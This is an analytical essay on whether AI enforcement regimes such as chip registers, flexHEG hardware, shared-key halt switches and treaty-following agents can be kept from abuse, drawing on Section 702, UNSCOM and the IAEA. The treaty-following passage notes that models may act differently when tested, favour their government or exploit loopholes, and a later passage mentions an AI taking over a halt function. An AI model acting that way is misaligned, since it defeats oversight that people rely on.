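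The first remedy achieved little. From 2019, FBI staff had to justify each search for an American, but they could pick a reason from a menu. In 2021 the FBI made them write out the facts, stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress made many of these rules law, required approval for almost every search for an American, and ordered the Justice Department to audit all such searches.

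Reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official summary, and the later figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) found that 98.5 percent of the searches between April and November 2024 followed the rules. Some officials now worry that staff avoid searches they should run because they fear making a mistake.

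However, searches involving politicians, journalists, religious organisations and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase need not mean abuse, since the FBI also searches for Americans whom foreign hackers may have attacked, but these searches have the most potential for political misuse.

#### Searches that nobody counted

The official figures may also be incomplete. In August 2024, four months after the new law took effect, Justice Department overseers learned that FBI staff were using a filtering tool to search for Americans without recording a reason or getting approval. Nobody counted or audited these searches, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports a warrant requirement. The department said it switched the tool off in early 2025. The center concludes that the true number of searches in 2024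 is probably unknowable.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) is more sympathetic, describing the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. On that view, the dispute is partly about whether filtering results an agent already has counts as a new search. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to similar tools at the FBI and other agencies, in an opinion that is still secret. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the public learned of the objection from the New York Times. In November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

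Some overseers have also become weaker. The FBI's internal audit office has never had enough staff, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would lose its own assistant director and become part of another division. President Trump dismissed PCLOB's three Democratic members in January 2025, and PCLOB published its 2026 findings as a staff report, without the approval of a full board.

#### A wider purpose and a missed deadline

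In 2024, Congress banned most searches made solely for evidence of a crime, but it also extended the power to cover intelligence on the international drug trade. The agencies had previously collected mainly on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments, so this extension is also function creep, even though legislators voted for it. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, continuing a long upward trend.

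Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance did not stop. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the law lets collection continue until the court's latest approval runs out. That will be on 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms, such as a warrant requirement.

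An expiry date gave opponents a chance to demand changes, but it did not make officials give up a power they valued. PCLOB found that 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information collected under Section 702. A government that came to rely on chip monitoring for intelligence would have a similar reason to keep it.

### Spying through weapons inspectors in Iraq

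After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The UN had few suitable experts, so governments lent it most of the inspectors. The United States also supplied much of the intelligence and equipment.

Iraq hid evidence, and from 1996 UNSCOM tried to expose this by intercepting the communications of the security units responsible. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find hidden documents could also aid the overthrow that Iraq feared.

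Iraq had long accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying, but its own record of lying to them made the accusation easy to dismiss. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was at least partly true. According to the Washington Post, US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military. American officials said they had helped inspectors overcome Iraqi concealment, and they denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government.

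By then the inspectors had left. They withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. This addressed the conflict of loyalties, but the new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. Iraq had already been obstructing inspections, so the spying was not the only reason for the four-year gap, but it gave Iraq a justification that other governments could no longer dismiss.

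### Nuclear inspections that kept to their purpose

The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked civilian nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s. Its standard agreement with member states limits these checks, known as safeguards, to verifying that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Inspectors mostly visit sites that the state has declared, where they count and measure nuclear material. The state can reject individual inspectors, and the agency must protect commercial secrets.

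The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers grew after the Gulf War. Before the war, its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because they looked mainly at what Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model for additional agreements that let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. But the purpose of inspections stayed the same, each state could decide whether to sign, and states that signed could still shield sensitive information during a visit.

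Not every inspected state regards the International Atomic Energy Agency as neutral. Iran has accused it of helping Israel and the United States, and suspended cooperation in July 2025 after the two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency denies the accusation. Even if the agency is neutral, its records of where a country keeps its uranium could help an attacker choose targets.

The need for consent helps explain why the agency has not become a general intelligence service, because a state that suspects spying can restrict access. But a state building a bomb can do the same, as North Korea did. The designers of an AI agreement would face a similar tradeoff, since inspectors whom no state could turn away would catch more violations but would have less reason to respect the limits on their powers.

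### Controls on encryption

Until the 1990s the US government treated exports of strong encryption software much like exports of weapons. Many companies sold weakened versions abroad because they could not get a licence for stronger ones. Officials argued that criminals would use encryption to keep the police from reading their communications, and proposed that products include a way for the government to read private messages. Prosecutors also investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose free encryption program had spread abroad over the internet.

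Programmers and companies could see these restrictions and fight them in public. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and federal courts ruled that such code was protected speech. Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in 1996 without charging him, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export limits. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

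The government gave up a power in this case, though not necessarily out of self-restraint. Software was so easy to copy that the controls burdened American companies without keeping encryption from foreigners. A power over scarce AI chips would work better, so governments might be less willing to give it up. Some of the damage also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened encryption that companies had once made for export.

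Lawmakers sometimes narrow a power before granting it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped drive the growth of FBI surveillance.

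### Facial recognition and protest in China

Individual cases show that abuse can happen but not how much difference a monitoring technology makes. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, examines that question for facial recognition in China. It compares 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, identified from a database of news reports, with records of almost three million government contracts.

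When unrest broke out in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. This suggests officials saw the technology as a way to control protest, though some may also have wanted it for ordinary policing.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Officials buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause protests. The researchers therefore used weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

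The study also found that in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, companies produced about 49 percent more software products than before, including products for commercial customers. This suggests a feedback loop in which protest leads the government to buy surveillance technology, the purchases help companies improve it, and the government can then control protest more effectively.

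The evidence on protest is indirect. News reports miss some protests, especially where the government censors the press. Areas with more facial recognition may also have had more police or stricter local officials, which could explain part of the difference, although the researchers tried to account for such factors. China also lacks the independent courts and free press that exposed and limited abuses in the United States, so the effect might be a very different size in the United States.

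Surveillance has also become much cheaper. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency once collected far more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked what its mass collection had achieved, the agency could point to little more than one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that current language models could combine social media posts, purchase records and camera images in real time, so that policy and budgets are now the main limits. If so, the risk may be greater than the FBI's record suggests, because its staff still had to choose whom to search for and read what they found.

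### Governments and AI companies in 2026

Governments have already used older powers against AI companies. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or exploit. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

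Officials said a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Anthropic sued, arguing the government was punishing it for its views. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI.

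The government used a security label against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms, which also put pressure on the company's other business. It could have bought its AI from another company instead. Critics fear that a licensing agency would use its power in a similar way, but the department did not need a new AI law to do this.

The brief ban on Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, stayed closer to its stated purpose. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the government worried that people could use the model for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The main objection is that the government acted without a licensing law or published standards. Alexander writes that, under the resulting system, companies "voluntarily" hold back models until they can satisfy the government that the safeguards work.

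The January policy on selling AI chips to China required more than the customer and security checks that Alexander compares with Plan A. Chipmakers also had to send the chips to an outside laboratory to confirm they were no more powerful than reported. Customers had to promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government. The stated aim was to cement American dominance in technology, but Alexander expects the sales to backfire by helping China.

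The promise about weights is the condition most relevant to function creep. It gives the government a say in what the buyer does with the models it trains, whereas performance tests and customer checks show what chips the buyer is getting. Officials may have good security reasons for wanting to know about a release, but a government that can attach conditions to a scarce product can use them to influence activities well beyond the sale.

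### What separated contained powers from abused ones

These cases are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often governments abuse such powers. Well-hidden abuse leaves no public record, and proper use attracts little attention. None of these powers was global. The US government could not stop foreigners from writing encryption software, and Iraq could expel inspectors, but people under a worldwide AI regime might have no equivalent way to escape it.

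Legal limits and oversight alone do not explain the difference. Section 702 had a written standard, an annual court review and regular audits, yet improper searches continued for years. Oversight eventually exposed and reduced them, but about eight years passed between the first signs of the problem and the 2024 law.

A more important difference is what the monitoring collects. Nuclear inspectors mainly measure material, and those measurements are little help in finding protesters. The FBI's data contained private messages that could be useful in almost any investigation. UNSCOM began with weapons sites but went on to intercept communications, which made its work far more useful to foreign intelligence agencies. On this evidence, a register of chips in large data centres carries less risk than a system that records what users ask AI models. That advantage will shrink if dangerous training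 becomes possible on a few chips.

Who does the monitoring also matters. The FBI investigates crimes as well as foreign threats, so its staff had other uses for the data. UNSCOM's inspectors came from governments with their own interests in Iraq. The atomic energy agency has a narrower job and depends on continued access to do it. An AI inspectorate made up of American and Chinese intelligence officers would be more like UNSCOM, although each side's officers would at least be watching for misuse by the other.

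People could also challenge encryption controls more easily because the controls were public. A company that couldn't export its software knew why, while a campaign donor had no way of knowing that the FBI had searched for their name. The Anthropic designation was also public, and the company was able to go to court within weeks. Rules that openly restrict companies may therefore be easier to correct than secret monitoring, even when the restrictions are severe.

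None of the older cases involved anything like Plan A's halt switches. The closest examples are the Fable ban and the Anthropic designation, each of which affected one company in a country with working courts. Anthropic could stay in business while it negotiated or sued, but a country whose data centres had suddenly stopped might not have time to do either.

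## Whether enforcement powers can be limited by design

FBI staff misused Section 702 data partly because the messages were already in their system and, for years, most searches needed nobody else's approval. People who design rules for AI can try to avoid both problems by limiting how much information enforcers collect and requiring them to get approval from others. They can also make powers expire and let outsiders review how officials use them.

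### Limiting what enforcers watch

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments leave consumer hardware and non-AI chips out of any controls on compute. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The US order, since revoked, took this approach by telling the Commerce Department to have cloud companies identify foreign customers who bought enough computing power to train a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model. Training such a model cost at least $100 million at the time.

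An exemption like this shrinks unless somebody keeps adjusting it. If computing power per dollar keeps growing about 1.5-fold a year, the same purchase will cost less than $2 million after ten years, and some universities and start-ups could afford it. The threshold would have to rise to keep exempting them, but better algorithms would give governments a reason to lower it. The US order already had a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help people design weapons. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the most powerful regulated systems to develop defences against dangerous models too small for these controls to catch.

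Manufacturers could also build chips that limit how many can work together effectively. Chips would exchange data at full speed within an approved group, but only slowly with chips outside it. Owners could then use a small group however they liked without anyone having to inspect their work. This is still a research idea, and engineers would have to find a speed limit that blocks large training runs without slowing other work.

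Sastry and colleagues would reserve preventive controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. Governments could deal with smaller harms after they occur, through fines and other penalties. That principle would rule out many of the other purposes for which officials might later want to use a chip register.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

Nuclear experts have developed "information barriers" to keep inspections from exposing more than they need to. These barriers confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement while hiding other details. Sastry and colleagues hoped that new technology could do the same for AI and reduce the result of a check to a single yes or no.

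Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a security system that could provide such answers. They call it a flexHEG, and it would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with another processor, the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
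2. While the AI chip works, the guarantee processor records what data the chip processed and how much computation it did. It signs these "receipts" with a secret key, so that outsiders can check that nobody forged them.
3. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their receipts. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to one model. The processors add these up to 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> and sign a statement that the total was below 10<sup>24</sup>.
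4. The inspector receives the statement and checks the signature. The developer keeps the exact total, the model and the training data private.
5. If someone tries to open the case, a separate mechanism erases the secret key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The mechanism could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The developer also has to account for all of its chips' capacity, including idle time, to prove that no forbidden run took place. The guarantee processors could do this accounting themselves and report only that the developer had kept the rule.

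A flexHEG could also show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply, which would put an upper limit on the distance between them. The result usually identifies only the country, and the chip could delay its reply to make the estimate even vaguer. For safety tests, the hardware could hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Researchers have built a prototype of this with existing security features.

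All this works only for claims exact enough for a computer to check, such as compliance with a limit on total FLOP, and not for claims like "this model is safe." A search for software flaws also looks much the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them. For vaguer claims, an inspector would have to see more of the records, perhaps in a controlled room and without taking copies. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually inspect the records instead and report only its conclusion. Until then, a narrow rule on the size of training runs will be much easier to check privately than a broad ban on dangerous research.

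A developer could also pass each check while defeating its purpose, by training several smaller models, each within the limit, and combining them into a more capable system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than one large model, so regulators could compensate with a lower limit. Regulators could also ask developers to report basic facts about their training runs, then look for many similar runs happening at once, though this would give up some privacy.

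### How close the hardware is

In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that engineers could build some version of a flexHEG, but warned that a very secure one could take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to software and firmware (the basic software stored on a device), as well as hardware added to existing chips or built into new ones. One shortcut is to use a server's network card as the guarantee processor.

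Some of the necessary technology already exists. Confidential computing, for example, protects data while a chip processes it and can prove what software the chip is running. When Petrie and colleagues wrote, the version for AI chips didn't support work spread across several chips, which large training runs require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Three months later, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server cases and openly published designs for the security features among the unsolved problems. FlashProve, a later advance from Anthropic, covers the use of models but not their training.

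Governments would also have to trust the hardware. A country that designed the guarantee processor could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to spy on other countries' chips or switch them off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is for rivals to design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Another is for each side to supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. The second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 to 10 percent.

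Inspectors could take random devices apart to look for sabotage. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. This could deter a government that needed many compromised chips for a secret training run, but not one that wanted to steal a model, because a single compromised device might be enough.

### Sharing control of a halt switch

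Governments can avoid creating a new power by using chips only to report information. Chips set up this way could not stop anyone's work, and their owners would know what they were disclosing. A government could still order owners to disclose the information, but it would have to enforce the order by ordinary means.

If governments do want to halt chips directly, they could divide control among several parties. Sastry and colleagues compare this with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people. As an invented example, suppose five parties hold keys to a halt switch, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of supporting a wrongful halt and a 20 percent chance of refusing a justified one. Requiring more of the keys for a halt would make a wrongful halt less likely, but would also make a justified one more likely to be blocked.

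| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that a justified halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 67% |

If one key is enough to halt the chips, they are safe from abuse only when all five parties behave well, a probability of 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4 percent. If all five keys are needed, a justified halt succeeds only when no party refuses, a probability of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent.

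The best number of keys depends on how bad a wrongful halt is compared with a failed one. If opportunities for the two mistakes arise equally often, two keys do the least harm when both mistakes are equally bad. Three are better if a wrongful halt is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a failed one. One key is best only if a failed halt is more than about 32 times as bad as a wrongful one. Someone who expects a failed halt to let an AI system take over the world might accept that ratio, while someone who mainly fears political abuse would want at least three keys.

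Collusion weakens the protection because the parties no longer decide independently. If three of the five always act together, a three-key switch has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful halt and a 20 percent chance of a failed one, the same as if one party held it alone. Even two allies who always act together raise those chances to about 0.7 percent and 10 percent. Parties that haven't conspired can still fail together, because the same false intelligence report could persuade all of them to halt a rival's chips, or the same fear of retaliation could stop them from acting.

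The violator may also hold a key. It would refuse to halt its own project, so if a halt required three of the five keys, three of the other four holders would have to agree, and the chance of failing to halt the project would rise from 5.8 to 18 percent. If a halt required all five keys, the violator could always block it, much as permanent members can block action in the UN Security Council. Plan A avoids this veto by letting either the United States or China order a halt alone. But if each had a 5 percent chance of abusing the switch, the chance of a wrongful halt would be almost 10 percent.

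Key holders also need enough information to judge whether a halt is justified, but rivals among them could use that information to copy the project. Carlsmith has the same worry about approving new systems. Sastry and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would confirm the relevant facts without revealing the rest, but these need more research. Even with good information, every party whose agreement is required would gain great power over technical progress.

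#### Switches that work by expiry

The owner of a chip controls its network connection and could block any shutdown command. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops unless it receives a new signed licence before the old one expires, so authorities can shut it down by not renewing.

The fewer signatures a chip needs to keep running, the more parties must refuse to sign before it halts. If it needs a signature from only one of five parties, it halts only if all five refuse, as in the bottom row of the table. If it needs all five signatures, any one party can stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states. That would protect owners well against political abuse, but with the example's probabilities, two-thirds of justified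 halts would fail.

Letting a licence expire is also a slow way to enforce rules unless the licence is short. If each licence lasted three months, a developer with 10,000 H100s could finish a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in three days, long before its licence expired. Daily licences would allow a quick response but make owners depend on the authorities every day.

### Putting time limits on powers

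Legislators often attach a sunset clause to a controversial power, so that it expires unless they renew it. The power can still outlast the law behind it, as happened with Section 702. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls on compute at least once a year to check whether thresholds have become too strict or too loose. They point to a US law that requires officials to review the list of controlled biological agents and toxins every two years.

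Expiry dates in chips can have the opposite effect from sunset clauses. A sunset clause ends a government power unless it is renewed. A flexHEG, however, might need new firmware every three months to keep its rules current, and would lock without it, so a missed deadline would stop the owner from using the chip. Anyone whose signature the update required could use the deadline to demand concessions. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could even refuse to sign, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

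The basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would require every approving state to sign a new rule but only some of them, such as a majority, to extend the existing rules. No state could then impose a new rule alone, and a disagreement would not automatically stop the world's AI. But requiring unanimity lets the state most willing to accept risk decide how strict new rules can be. And if extensions need too few signatures, a few states might agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of their own data centres.

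The chips could also fall back on a permanent set of minimum rights for their owners when the current rules expired. Owners could always run small clusters and anything the authorities had once approved, such as ordinary use of a particular model. This would sharply reduce what anyone could gain by withholding a signature. But it would also make mistakes nearly impossible to correct, because no authority could remove a right that turned out to contain a loophole or cover a dangerous model.

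A simpler protection is to let owners decline updates. They would accept a new rule only if it gave them more freedom, so restrictions could loosen but never tighten. Governments would therefore have to start with very strict rules, and they could not force owners to fix security flaws. Better algorithms might eventually make even the permitted computations dangerous.

### Reviewing the enforcers

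Some of the most useful safeguards need no new hardware. Sastry and colleagues want the law to limit which controls regulators can impose, whom they can regulate and what information they can demand. Regulators would have to publish proposed rules for comment and report on their activities. Courts could review their decisions, and whistleblowers and internal inspectors could expose misconduct.

Governments have long experience with these methods, but courts and auditors took years to reduce the FBI's improper searches. Courts and auditors under an international agreement might have even less power, because no court can force the United States or China to admit inspectors or hand over records.

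Hardware could give reviewers better evidence. A signed operating licence proves that an authority issued it, so inspectors could check whether officials had made exceptions for their own projects. Petrie and colleagues say a government would find it harder to prove that it had not issued a licence for a particular chip. That proof would be especially valuable when a rival claimed to have lost some of its chips, because chips without licences could not run in a hidden data centre.

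### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Limits on chips do not determine how governments use the AI systems they already have. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing governments' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to obey instructions unless doing so would break a specified treaty. This could replace some inspections of what governments tell their agents to do. It could also restore some of the restraint lost when AI replaces staff who might refuse illegal orders or talk to journalists. The paper cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

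Before acting, the agent would look for treaty clauses that its goal or plan might break and consider how those clauses could plausibly be read. If the text was unclear, it could consult rulings from a body named in the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a violation and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. For example, if inspectors could investigate only suspected violations, their AI agent might refuse to search chip records for information about an opposition politician.

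AI systems can already produce good legal arguments. In 2025, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to a leading international law competition, and judges gave them average to superior scores, with some nearly perfect. The judges thought the writing was clear and well organised but the legal analysis was weaker. In another set of experiments, models correctly described the method for identifying unwritten rules of international law but did not use it to reach their answers.

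Governments might accept agents whose reasoning they did not fully understand if both sides liked the answers in enough test cases. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might also favour the government it works for, or find a loophole, for instance by concluding that a treaty binds states but not the software they use. The parties could close that loophole by naming their agents in the treaty.

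A company or government that trained the agents would have much of the control, because it could use training or hidden instructions to influence how they interpreted the treaty. Publishing the instructions would help, but each side would still have to check that the other was running the published version. FlexHEGs might confirm this for agents on sealed chips, but a government could still give sensitive work to an agent on other hardware, or to people. Whoever chose the members of the body that interpreted the treaty would also influence every agent that followed its rulings.

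### How the limits could fail

A later government might remove limits that an earlier one had accepted. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, called for hardware without covert surveillance channels. In the original design, the rules would also have prevented future updates from adding some kinds of surveillance. Petrie and colleagues consider this "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Engineers would need an exact definition of a forbidden update, and permanent firmware that worked correctly from the start. The people in power might also refuse to limit their own powers.

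A more practical remedy is to require several governments to sign any change. The cryptography for this exists, but no one has tested it for governing the world's AI chips. A country with its own chip factories could still leave the system gradually by making chips without guarantee processors, though this would give other countries some warning.

In an emergency, officials may say they have no time to collect signatures. International rules could allow one party to order a two-day halt and require three parties to extend it. In the five-party example, the chance of a brief wrongful halt would remain 22.6 percent, but the chance of a lasting one would fall to 0.12 percent. The rules would also have to prevent a party from ordering repeated brief halts. This compromise, too, is untested, and two days without AI could do serious damage if hospitals or banks depended on it.

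IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the same hardware could also prove that models had passed safety tests, protect intellectual property and let companies export chips more widely. These uses would give companies a reason to pay for it, but data centres might then install it long before governments agreed on who should control it. A majority of states could later use it to slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival. The operator of a location server could disable particular chips by refusing to answer their requests.

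Governments could reduce the danger from location servers by hiding each chip's identity and accepting answers from several countries' servers. Omitting the halt function would give stronger protection but would also rule out a quick response to violations. Officials might misuse a remote halt function, and Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or an AI system outside human control could take it over. Shared keys would not help if the attacker found a flaw that bypassed them.

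Legislators might also adopt the controls and leave out the parts meant to spread power, as Alexander fears they would with Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms. To guard against this, the law could make the ban on new open-weight models take effect only after companies have published their algorithms, and end if the publication requirement ends. But a later legislature could still amend the law to keep the ban without the requirement.

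Two countries that don't trust each other to adopt the whole agreement could adopt it in stages. One would lock a small share of its chips into an agreed rule for a fixed period, then wait for the other to do the same before adding more. Neither government could remove the restriction on its own chips early. Working in stages would limit what either country lost if the other stopped halfway, though it could not make either legislature pass the rest of the agreement.

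Petrie and colleagues also describe a way for a leading country to share AI without being able to withdraw access later. The leading country would install its model on sealed chips in another country, which could use the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Nobody has tested this arrangement between rival states. It would also spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it, and the leading country could still build a better model and refuse to share it.

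## Whether a world with enforcement is safer than one without it

Courts, shared keys and expiry dates can reduce the danger from enforcement powers, but they can't remove it. A government deciding whether to join an enforcement regime has to weigh the danger that remains against the catastrophes the regime might prevent. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the regime.
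- r is the share of that chance that the regime removes.
- x is the chance of lasting domination that the regime adds.
- w is how bad lasting domination is compared with the catastrophe.

The regime does more good than harm, on average, when r × p is greater than w × x.

Suppose p is 10 percent and the regime would halve it. If domination is as bad as the catastrophe (w = 1), the regime is worth having as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points of domination risk. If p is only 1 percent and the regime would cut it by a fifth, the limit is 0.2 points. The table gives the limit on x, in percentage points, for these and other values.

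| p | r | Limit if w = 0.5 | Limit if w = 1 | Limit if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

Someone who believes the first row could accept a regime that most people would find frightening, while someone who believes the last row would reject a regime with even a slight chance of ending in tyranny.

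The comparison leaves out other harms, such as the delay to medical advances that Koonin expects from a halt. It also treats p as a fixed number, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology. So p should be the risk that would remain under whatever milder rules governments would otherwise adopt. Suppose the risk is 20 percent with no rules, 14 percent with domestic safety rules alone, and 10 percent under a strict regime. Compared with the domestic rules, the strict regime reduces the risk by only 4 percentage points, rather than the 10 it gains over having no rules.

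Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much milder rules could achieve. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, and wants companies to wait before using new models for AI research. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

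### Which numbers each side would choose

Supporters of a halt assume a high p. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable, because governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents. Kokotajlo's personal estimates imply that Plan A would cut the risk from more than 50 percent to about 15 percent. Supporters also assume a high r, since they think controls on chips and research could hold off superintelligence. Scher and colleagues probably put w below 1, because they think humanity could survive an extreme concentration of power among people but probably not a superintelligence that takes power.

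Kapoor and Narayanan would choose a low r, because they expect capable models to spread within months whatever governments do. If a regime removed only a twentieth of a 10 percent risk, the risk would fall by half a percentage point. They also think the true risk of an AI takeover may be zero, and they expect governments to keep their new powers, which makes x positive.

Critics of enforcement powers agree that x is large but disagree about the other variables. Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely, so r would be negative and the regime would fail the test even if x were zero. Caplan suspects that people exaggerate p. Carlsmith supports restraint, but in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) he calls it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of restraint would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power.

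Published estimates can't settle these disagreements, because all of them are personal judgments or rough calculations. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives one of the highest estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and Scher and colleagues collect several others. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, estimates the risk of domination using what it calls "a highly simplified calculation".

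| Estimate | Outcome | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 percent | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | Irving, 2026 |
| 10 to 25 percent | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Amodei |
| 20 percent | AI turns out to be catastrophic | Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, 2023 |
| At least 10 percent, according to 38 percent of respondents | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | AI researchers surveyed in 2023 |
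| Below 1 percent | Totalitarian rule that lasts for millennia or forever | 80,000 Hours |
| 5 percent within 1,000 years | A totalitarian world government that then lasts at least 1,000 years | Caplan |

These figures estimate different things. A "catastrophic" outcome might include a permanent dictatorship, in which case adding domination separately as x would count it twice. Some people may also have allowed for the rules they expect governments to adopt, which would make their estimates lower than p.

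The estimate from 80,000 Hours covers every route to totalitarianism, not just the abuse of AI rules. If it is right, even a regime that doubled the danger would add less than one point. That would be acceptable under the 5-point limit in the first example but could be too much under the 0.2-point limit in the second.

Whether enforcement makes the world safer also depends on when it starts. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, says there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If Decker is right, a regime that began today would do little at first to prevent such a catastrophe, while officials could start abusing it immediately. But if governments waited three years, they would have more untracked chips to find.

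### Whether the race would concentrate power anyway

The examples so far assume that enforcement makes domination more likely. Scher and colleagues think it may make domination less likely, which would make x negative. They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But on the present course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government partners, and with little public oversight. If the company could control it, the most powerful technology in the world would belong to "perhaps 1-10 individuals".

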